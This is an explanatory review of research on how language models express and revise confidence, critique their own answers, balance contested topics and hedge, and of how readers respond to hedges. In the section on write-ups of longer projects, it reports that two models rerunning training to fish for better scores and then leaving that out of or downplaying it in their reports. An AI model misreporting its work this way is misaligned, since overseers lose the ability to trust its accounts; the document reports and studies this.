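Most of this improvement came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. The right answer was always among the alternatives, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so GPT-4o's average confidence on the questions it attempted was at most about 83% without the options and at least about 70% with them. Confidence therefore fell by at most 13 points, while accuracy rose by at least 35. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where accuracy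 was already closer to confidence, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

When shown the options, GPT-4o picked a wrong one on 137 SimpleQA questions that it had answered correctly without them, but it improved on 1,569 others. A purer test of considering the opposite would show the model only wrong alternatives.

A model can become more confident even after hearing objections. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue opposite sides of policy motions over three rounds and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. In 60 debates between different models, the average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. The two sides' chances have to add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50% throughout, however good the arguments were. When models debated copies of themselves and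 were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose to 57.1%.

These figures are chances of winning a debate on an assigned side, so they are weak evidence about confidence in a factual answer. Asking models to consider why their opponent could win worked better than only showing them the opponent's arguments. With that prompt, confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, though 70.1% is still 20 points too high on average. Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably establish who had won, so it is also unclear whether the losing side became less sure than the winning side.

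### Grading a list of reasons

None of these experiments graded the reasons themselves. To do that, a tester can take a batch of right and wrong answers and make the same request after each one. The tester then splits each list the model gives into separate reasons and passes them to a grader who does not know which answers are right. The grader asks two questions about each reason.

- Is it specific to the case? A simple way to tell is to move the reason to another answer in the batch. If it fits just as well there, it is generic.
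- Can someone check it? A checkable reason makes clear what to look up and what result would show that the answer is wrong. "Sources may disagree" does neither.

The tester then uses the answer key to check whether any reason identifies the actual error. A reason that only comes close does not count. If the assistant gave the wrong year because it used the year the arch closed, "this may be the year the arch closed" counts, but "people often confuse dates" does not.

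This last grade should be kept separate because a right answer has no fault to name, so the grade will always distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the lists look identical to a reader. It measures how useful the lists are once someone has checked them. To test a list as a warning before anyone has checked it, the tester has to use something a reader can see, such as the number of specific reasons.

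### A worked example

Suppose one user asks an assistant how many days there are from 20 February to 10 March 2027, and another asks the same about 2028. The assistant answers 18 both times, which is right for 2027 but a day short for 2028, a leap year. Both users then ask for reasons the answer could be wrong.

A generic list might consist of the first three reasons in the table in both conversations. A specific list would include the fourth reason for 2028 and the fifth for 2027.

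| Reason | Specific? | Checkable? | Names the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date calculations are easy to get wrong | No | No | No |
| The assistant has not looked at a calendar | No | No, since even if true it would not show an error | No |
| Some people count both the first and the last day | No, it fits any span of dates | Yes, by asking the user | No |
| February 2028 has 29 days, and the count assumed 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
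| The count would be a day short if 2027 were a leap year | Yes | Yes | No, there is no fault |

A lenient grader might give the third reason credit for the 2028 answer, because counting both days would raise the total to 19, which happens to be correct. But counting both days would also raise the 2027 total, which was already correct at 18. A tester who looked only at the wrong answer could easily miss this.

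A specific list is not in itself a sign that the answer is wrong either, because both conversations have one. The specific lists are useful because the reader can check them against a calendar, which shows that the answer for 2028 is wrong and the answer for 2027 is right. The generic list gives the reader nothing to look up.

Checking takes time, so the length of the list matters too. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. If it gives five reasons each answer could be wrong, and names the actual fault in 12 of the wrong answers, a reader has to check 500 reasons to find 12 faults, or about 42 reasons per fault. If the user asks only for the most likely error, and the assistant names the fault in 10 of the wrong answers, the reader finds two fewer faults but has only 100 reasons to check, or 10 per fault.

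## Judging self-checks, critiques and revisions

When a model only lists reasons its answer may be wrong, the reader still has to check the answer. Users can also tell the model to check it, often in the same prompt that raises the doubt, as in "You may well be wrong, so check your work carefully."

### Doubting and checking

*DoubtBench* measures the effects of doubt and checking separately with 6,400 short puzzles, such as keeping a running count, following a rule that changes partway through, or finding the cheapest route. Its four prompts contain the doubt wording, the instruction to check, both, or neither. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained over the neutral prompt.

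| | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt wording | 0 | +15.0 |
| Doubt wording | +12.1 | +15.6 |

The doubt wording gains 12.1 points over the neutral prompt, but the instruction to check gains more than that without the doubt wording. A study that compared only the doubt wording with the neutral prompt would miss this. Adding doubt to the instruction to check gains only another 0.6 points. Qwen did better on 551 puzzles and worse on 514 than with the instruction to check alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

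The benchmark's main measure, the Conditional Doubt Effect (CDE), is the accuracy with both instructions minus the accuracy with the instruction to check alone. Every puzzle comes in a short version and in a version that asks the model to show its steps, and the CDE averages the two:

$$\text{CDE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(A_{\text{doubt+check}} - A_{\text{check}}\bigr)_{\text{short}} + \bigl(A_{\text{doubt+check}} - A_{\text{check}}\bigr)_{\text{steps}}\Bigr]$$

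where $A$ is accuracy. The figures in the table come from the short version. When the puzzle asked for steps, adding doubt to checking lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.44 points, so its CDE is (0.58 − 3.44)/2 = −1.43.

Doubt and checking may both have helped Qwen mainly by getting it to write out its working. Checking raised its accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across the two versions, but the gain must have been only about 0.4 points when the puzzle already asked for steps. On the short version, Qwen was about 40 points less accurate when told to check without showing any working than when just told to check.

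Comparing doubt wording with only a neutral prompt can also hide a benefit. On the short version, the doubt wording alone lowered Phi 3.5 Mini's accuracy by 0.3 points, but adding it to the instruction to check raised accuracy by 5.3 points.

Across six models, the CDE ranged from −1.43 points for Qwen to +2.59 for Phi, with three models positive and three negative. The effects on particular kinds of puzzle were larger, from about −8.4 to +8.9 points, and could be positive for one kind and negative for another in the same model.

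All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark tested only one wording of each instruction. Rephrasing the puzzles sometimes turned a small gain into a small loss. The figures therefore can't show whether doubt wording would help a large current model. They suggest starting with a plain instruction to check, and adding doubt only if a trial shows a further gain.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

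*DoubtBench* measures accuracy, so it can't show whether a self-check flags wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues tested this question on AI coding agents, which work through programming tasks in many steps by reading and editing files. They gave three frontier models of the time the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files.

A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance of success at three points.

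- Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but could not change or run anything.
- During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch, meaning the set of changes to the code. In one variant, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
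|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the estimates in the table were far too high on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or above, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

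Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents tell success from failure. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher before the work, although each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the agent more confident and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. In one task, involving a browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a setting's exact name. After seeing the patch, it gave 82% and remarked that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

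A different model would not necessarily have been a better judge. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's patches than in Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets.

### Losing confidence midway

The agents became less confident as they worked. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter marks, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. On average, their confidence in tasks that would succeed stayed within 5 points of their confidence in tasks that would fail, so the decline is little evidence that they were noticing problems. Claude's confidence fell further on the tasks that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38.

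Calibration scores alone would have made this doubt look more useful than it was. Between the 25% and 50% marks, Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 because its lower estimates were closer to its low success rate, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its later estimates may have been more informative, but how much confidence it lost had no significant relationship with failure.

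### Looking for bugs

The standard prompt asked the agent to review the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. The bug-finding prompt told the agent its job was to find problems, including unusual cases the patch might not handle. Calibration improved for all three models with the bug-finding prompt. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high.

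GPT's improvement came from a nearly uniform drop in confidence, 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed. AUROC did not improve. Applying Platt scaling to its original estimates, without any bug-finding, reduced ECE to 0.01.

The other two models lost more confidence on failed patches than on successful ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A useful warning would show this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Gemini had solved only 22 of the tasks, so there was little data on its successes.

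In the best cases, the bug-finding prompt produced something a person could check. One patch for the Open Library website added a single line to fetch a missing identifier, and the standard review estimated an 85% chance that it would work. The bug-finding agent followed the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%. The patch failed. On another failed patch, the bug-finding agent dismissed its concerns as minor and lowered the estimate only from 92% to 85%. Bug-finding cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

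### Write-ups of longer projects

Models can also give misleading accounts of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's did not improve performance.

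Fable and Sol both made their results look better in their write-ups than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Both recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the results, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also overstated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged earlier work they had drawn on.

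A direct question such as "How many runs did you do, and which ones did you leave out?" might have revealed some of this. But a model that omits reruns from its report could also omit them from a critique of the report, so a reader would still need to check the reply against the record of the runs.

### Early tests of revision

A self-check that only produces an estimate doesn't change the answer, but a revision may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

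Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options were often somewhat relevant to the question, so the request to reconsider may have pushed the model toward one of them.

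Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. The key prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it isn't available when people ask a model questions they can't already answer.

Other reported gains came from a weak first prompt or an unfair comparison. In one writing task, the revision prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. Putting those instructions in the first prompt raised the initial score from 53.0 to 81.8, and revision then lowered it to 75.1. In another test, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated arithmetic problems and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

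Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested ten models with a shorter request. After the models answered a classification question, they received one of five challenges. They changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. It fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

All ten models nevertheless changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it would change about 35 of the 116 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and about 92 of the 884 right ones. About 28% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 12% of all its first answers. A change was therefore a good reason to look the answer up, but a poor reason to accept the new one, because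 the first answer had usually been right.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones also abandon right answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models arguments against their answers and found large differences in how often they abandoned correct ones. Accuracy did not reveal these differences, so a model that scores well on ordinary tests may still be easy to talk out of a right answer. Models gave way more often when the argument was attributed to them, which is a concern for self-critique, where the objections really are the model's own.

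### When revision helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Five newer models revised their answers to reasoning problems, expert questions and word games without outside help. Revision improved the models' pooled results on every set.

The gains were largest on SAT, a kind of logic problem. The model is given a formula of many clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%.

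The researchers also had two other models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy it is to verify an answer. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on sorting words, where answers are easy to verify, and fell by 4.3 points on recommending films, where they aren't. This makes sense because a model that can't tell whether its answer is right has no good basis for deciding whether to change it.

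Some of the gain on SAT may come from the weakness in first prompts that Huang and colleagues described. The revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked. The study also had no control in which the models simply tried again.

A model may also revise its answers whether or not they are wrong. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues, it changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Even without an answer key, a tester who sees such a high revision rate can suspect that the review doesn't separate bad answers from good ones.

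### Pressure to change

Revision results can vary widely between models, even on the same task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

To isolate the effect of the revision prompt, part of the study had eleven models reconsider the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions under five instructions, ranging from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. This part covers only one set of questions and gives no margins of error, but its results agree with the older finding that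 "I don't think so, are you sure?" is more harmful than "Are you sure?"

Revising only selected answers may work better than revising all of them. Zhang trained small programs to choose which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as its token probabilities. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But on the questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the final test questions were separate from those used to build the programs.

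### Repeated self-critique

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models reread a question and their own reasoning, look for gaps or ambiguities, and revise their answer and stated confidence. The models repeated this five times, and each time they could see all their earlier attempts.

On average, ECE and AUROC both improved slightly on mathematical questions but got worse on factual ones, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation but has nothing new to compare a remembered fact with. Accuracy did not noticeably improve on either kind of question.

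On both mathematical and factual questions, the Llama model became less confident with each round, while the Qwen model became more confident. These shifts largely reflected each model's general tendency, but a user who saw only the final figures might have thought that Llama had found problems with its answers and that Qwen had confirmed its own.

The average improvement in mathematics did not extend to every model at every stage. After one round of critique, the ECE of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on altered competition problems rose from 0.480 to 0.516. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.27, so it was still usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

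Critiques from a better-informed source were more useful. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned models on critiques by GPT-4o, which compared each answer with a reference solution. On factual questions that need several steps of reasoning, the training lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.226 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC from 0.612 to 0.644. One round of self-critique had made both measures slightly worse.

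### Counting the changes

The table counts the changes in each direction for seven cases from the two 2026 studies of revision.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT problems | 81 of 234 | 5 | 76 | +30.3 points | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 22 of 200 | 17 | 22 | +2.5 points | Stav and colleagues |
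| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 140 of 400 | 53 | 51 | −0.5 points | Stav and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | 230 of 1,319 | 44 | 381 | +25.5 points | Zhang |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school arithmetic | 1,049 of 1,319 | 44 | 130 | +6.5 points | Zhang |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no questions | 2,807 of 3,270 | 40 | 96 | +1.7 points | Zhang |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 2,921 of 3,270 | 159 | 122 | −1.1 points | Zhang |

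The net effect is the change in accuracy:

$$\text{net effect} = \frac{(\text{wrong to right}) - (\text{right to wrong})}{\text{all answers}}$$

For Llama 3.1 70B, this is (122 − 159)/3,270, or −1.1 percentage points. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the numerator.

A small net effect can hide many right answers that were changed to wrong ones. Claude Haiku gained 2.5 points on the expert questions, but it abandoned 17 of its 22 right answers. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, since it got only 11% right at first. Even so, a user given one of those 17 answers would have been better off without the revision. The gain could also be due to chance, since only 39 changes affected correctness, with 22 correcting a wrong answer and 17 replacing a right one.

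The net effect also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If $a$ is the share that were right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\text{net effect} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, 19.1% compared with 5.4%, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell 1.1. This happened because the smaller model started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones, while the larger started with 349 wrong and 2,921 right. The smaller model's first answers were also suspiciously poor. Only 17% were right, while the much older Llama 2 70B got 62% on the same kind of arithmetic in tests by Huang and colleagues, so revision may partly have made up for a bad first prompt.

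Setting the net effect to zero gives the initial accuracy above which revision does more harm than good:

$$a = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

The first-answer accuracy at which revision breaks even is about 87% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose first answers were 89% right, and about 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the smaller model got 80% of easier questions right at first and revised at the same rates, revision would lower its accuracy by about 8 points (0.2 × 35.0 − 0.8 × 19.1). The rates may well change with the questions, so a developer who has tested revision on hard questions should measure the rates again before using revision on easy ones.

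## Judging balanced answers and readers' trust in them

A reply that gives both sides is harder to judge than a revised answer, which someone can mark right or wrong. An assistant told to "give both sides" usually produces an even-toned reply, and every statement in it may be true. The reply can still misrepresent the evidence by giving a weak case as much space as a strong one, which journalists call false balance.

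### Two questions about one vaccine

The question "Should schools be allowed to turn away children who haven't had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine?" is mostly about values. People who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about how to weigh a parent's freedom against the safety of other children. A good answer can set out both positions without choosing between them.

"Does the vaccine cause autism?" is a question of fact, and the evidence is lopsided. Suppose one assistant answers it like this:

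"This remains a sensitive topic. Some parents and campaigners point to a 1998 study and to children who received a diagnosis soon after vaccination. Others point to large studies that found no link. Families should weigh both perspectives carefully."

Another assistant answers:

"No. Large studies in several countries have found no link. The 1998 study involved twelve children, and the journal later retracted it. Signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine, which is why some parents suspect a connection."

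A fact-checker would find no false statements in the first answer, but a reader who knew nothing about the subject would wrongly conclude that the question was open. The second answer is just as fair to worried parents, because it explains why the suspicion arose, but it also tells them what the evidence supports.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a country should build nuclear power stations depends partly on how often reactors fail and partly on how much people today owe to those who will inherit the waste. Anyone judging a balanced answer to such a question should separate out the factual parts first, because balance that suits one part may mislead in another.

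### What even-handedness scores measure

Developers have put a lot of work into measuring political balance. Anthropic published its automated test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which each pair of prompts addresses the same contentious topic from opposing political perspectives. The 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics and included requests for essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three criteria.

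- Even-handedness is whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a reply acknowledges the other side, including through caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals are replies that decline the request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
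| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Caveats acknowledging the other side were a poor indicator of even-handedness. They appeared at similar rates in answers from Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4, but Llama 4 scored about 30 points lower on even-handedness than the other two.

None of the three criteria covers whether the replies are true, although Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude. The even-handedness criterion could penalise accuracy. Some prompts ask what research supports a position. If thirty good studies support one position and two support its opposite, accurate replies will present evidence of different strength, but the grader looks for similar strength.

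OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five signs of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and declining to engage without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

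The rule on selective coverage applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a plain "no" to the vaccine question wouldn't break it. But inaccuracy isn't one of OpenAI's five signs of bias. OpenAI notes that a reply can be biased even when its individual facts are correct. A reply could also get its facts wrong in a neutral tone and show none of the five signs.

Measuring bias and accuracy separately is reasonable, as long as nobody takes a high score on one as evidence of the other. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, gave two of those models its own 36 pairs of mirror prompts, and an outside judge model rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed.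 Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm 99%, because a model that was even-handed on only 92% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

Accuracy may matter more to users than these scores suggest. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. People asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. They more often asked questions like where a candidate stands on an issue, which usually have a right answer.

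### Guidance on evasive answers

Developers' written guidance includes distinctions that the scores leave out. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on politically sensitive topics. The first vaccine answer fails by that standard. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". It says excessive caveats make a reply longer and worse.

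Under OpenAI's "Seeking the Truth Together" principle, ChatGPT should be objective by default. In its bias evaluation, OpenAI says that a model may match a user's tone, but that the user's slant should not affect the model's reasoning, coverage or grasp of the facts.

The constitution's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which present a claim as true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both parties understand are not the speaker's own view. Anthropic counts counterarguments that a user has requested as performative. Claude can therefore list five objections to its own answer without breaking these norms, even if none of the objections reflects its considered view. A user who wants to know whether Claude stands by the answer needs to ask directly, for example how likely the answer is to be right.

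An answer can also be one-sided for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice.

### How graders treat hedges

Whether graders reward or penalize hedging seems to depend on what they are judging. When judging quality or correctness, they tend to mark down hedged answers, as earlier sections described for reward models, GPT-4o and some human raters.

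Graders of even-handedness can make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes running 250 of its prompts again with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. Staff who read the replies found that GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A reply could get credit for balance by acknowledging that the issue was complex.

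This is some of the closest evidence available that evasive wording can pass for balance, but Anthropic doesn't say how often it happened. The agreement rate between graders wouldn't have revealed the problem. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, and the mistakes were among the other 8%. If both graders had shared GPT-5's weakness, they would have agreed even more often.

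A tester can guard against both mistakes by separately scoring whether the reply did what the user asked, whether its conclusion is right, and whether it treats the other side fairly. A vague reply then fails on the first score, even if it sounds balanced.

### Claude's hedging about itself

A balanced answer is hardest to judge when nobody knows how strong the evidence is. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it was conscious, it described "functional signatures" of experience, such as something that seemed like curiosity, and said it didn't know whether any real experience was behind them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that they did not think they were conscious.

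The essay *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* compares these replies and considers two possible explanations for Claude's. Training may have rewarded uncertain replies and penalised confident ones. Or Anthropic may have given Claude its reasons for being uncertain and let Claude consider them without penalising disagreement, and Claude came to agree. Both would produce the same words, but the uncertainty would be connected to the model's other beliefs only in the second case.

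The essay's evidence mainly supports the first explanation. Anthropic has given "genuine uncertainty about one's own nature" as an example of a trait that it may want Claude to have but that a model might not pick up from fiction, where it is rare. Kyle Fish of Anthropic said in an interview that the company aims for replies that reflect the company's own uncertainty. He added that it would also want them to reflect any independent perspective Claude has, but that they are "overwhelmingly shaped by how we decide to train them". The essay argues that shaping replies this way would undermine Anthropic's own aims, because the constitution calls for values that Claude has examined and endorsed, and a performed self-description would fit poorly with that.

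Anthropic has partly conceded the point in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on testing the model, which the essay quotes. The model often hedged about its experiences, saying things like "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic traced some of these replies with influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. The results often included training data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over consciousness. Anthropic called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative", and wrote that it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions. The essay takes this to imply that Anthropic had done so with Mythos, but the wording is ambiguous, and the essay asks Anthropic to clarify.

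The main reply is that nobody knows the right level of confidence. In the constitution, Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and accepts that some questions about AI sentience may never be fully resolved. If so, a flat yes and a flat no would both go beyond the evidence. "I don't know" could accurately summarize what people know even if the model learned to say it in training, just as a student can be right to repeat a textbook's statement that a question is open.

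Both sides can be right because they address different questions. The reply defends the hedge as a description of the public evidence, while the charge of performance is that the hedge reveals nothing about Claude itself. That charge is plausible, because a model trained to express uncertainty would do so whether or not it had experiences. The denials from GPT-5.4 and Gemini are open to the same charge if those models were trained to deny having experiences. No one can calculate an AUROC for any of these replies without an answer key.

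A tester can still examine nearby questions that do have answers, such as whether the model will solve a particular problem or would give the same answer if asked again. If the model professes the same deep uncertainty about these regardless of how its predictions turn out, the hedge is probably a habit. According to the essay, the pattern also turns up in unrelated conversations, which also suggests a habit. How often a model brings up the subject is a separate matter, because a caveat about consciousness can be correct and still be out of place in a reply about something else.

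### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge can prevent a mistake only if it changes what the reader does. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could search the web. For one group, some answers had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

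| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy. The smaller improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance, and people without the AI were the most accurate.

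Random hedges could help because they made people more cautious, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. In the test of impersonal hedges, people followed right answers 94.8% of the time without a hedge and 83.1% with one. They followed wrong answers 67.2% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one. Trust therefore fell by similar amounts, 11.7 percentage points for right answers and 15.2 for wrong ones.

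The benefit would probably disappear with a more reliable system. If readers reacted in the same way to an assistant that was wrong one time in ten, an impersonal hedge placed at random would lower their accuracy by about 9 points (0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2). It would raise their accuracy only if the assistant were wrong more than about 43% of the time. For first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points on right answers and raised it by 8.4 on wrong ones, the threshold is roughly 30%. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

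Participants still found meaning in the hedges. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 thought the system could not answer that particular question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful.

Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites this experiment in recommending first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

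Newer evidence suggests the warning is justified. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a human instructor describes a piece and an AI, here GPT-4.1, has to find and place it. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. In the study, 210 people judged the AI's moves from the instructor's position, and most of them could not see the board. The table shows how often they would have accepted a move.

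| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

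People could not tell right moves from wrong ones when they saw only the original message. A precise description helped considerably because people could compare it with what they had asked for, and it did not make the AI sound any less confident.

The researchers used the answer key to place the accurate hedges. Acceptance of the wrong moves that these hedges flagged fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges added.

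The AI's own hedges were much less accurate. GPT-4.1 had separately stated how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and a hedge appeared whenever those probabilities were spread widely enough. These hedges flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so about 69% of flagged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the flagged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the flagged right moves fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

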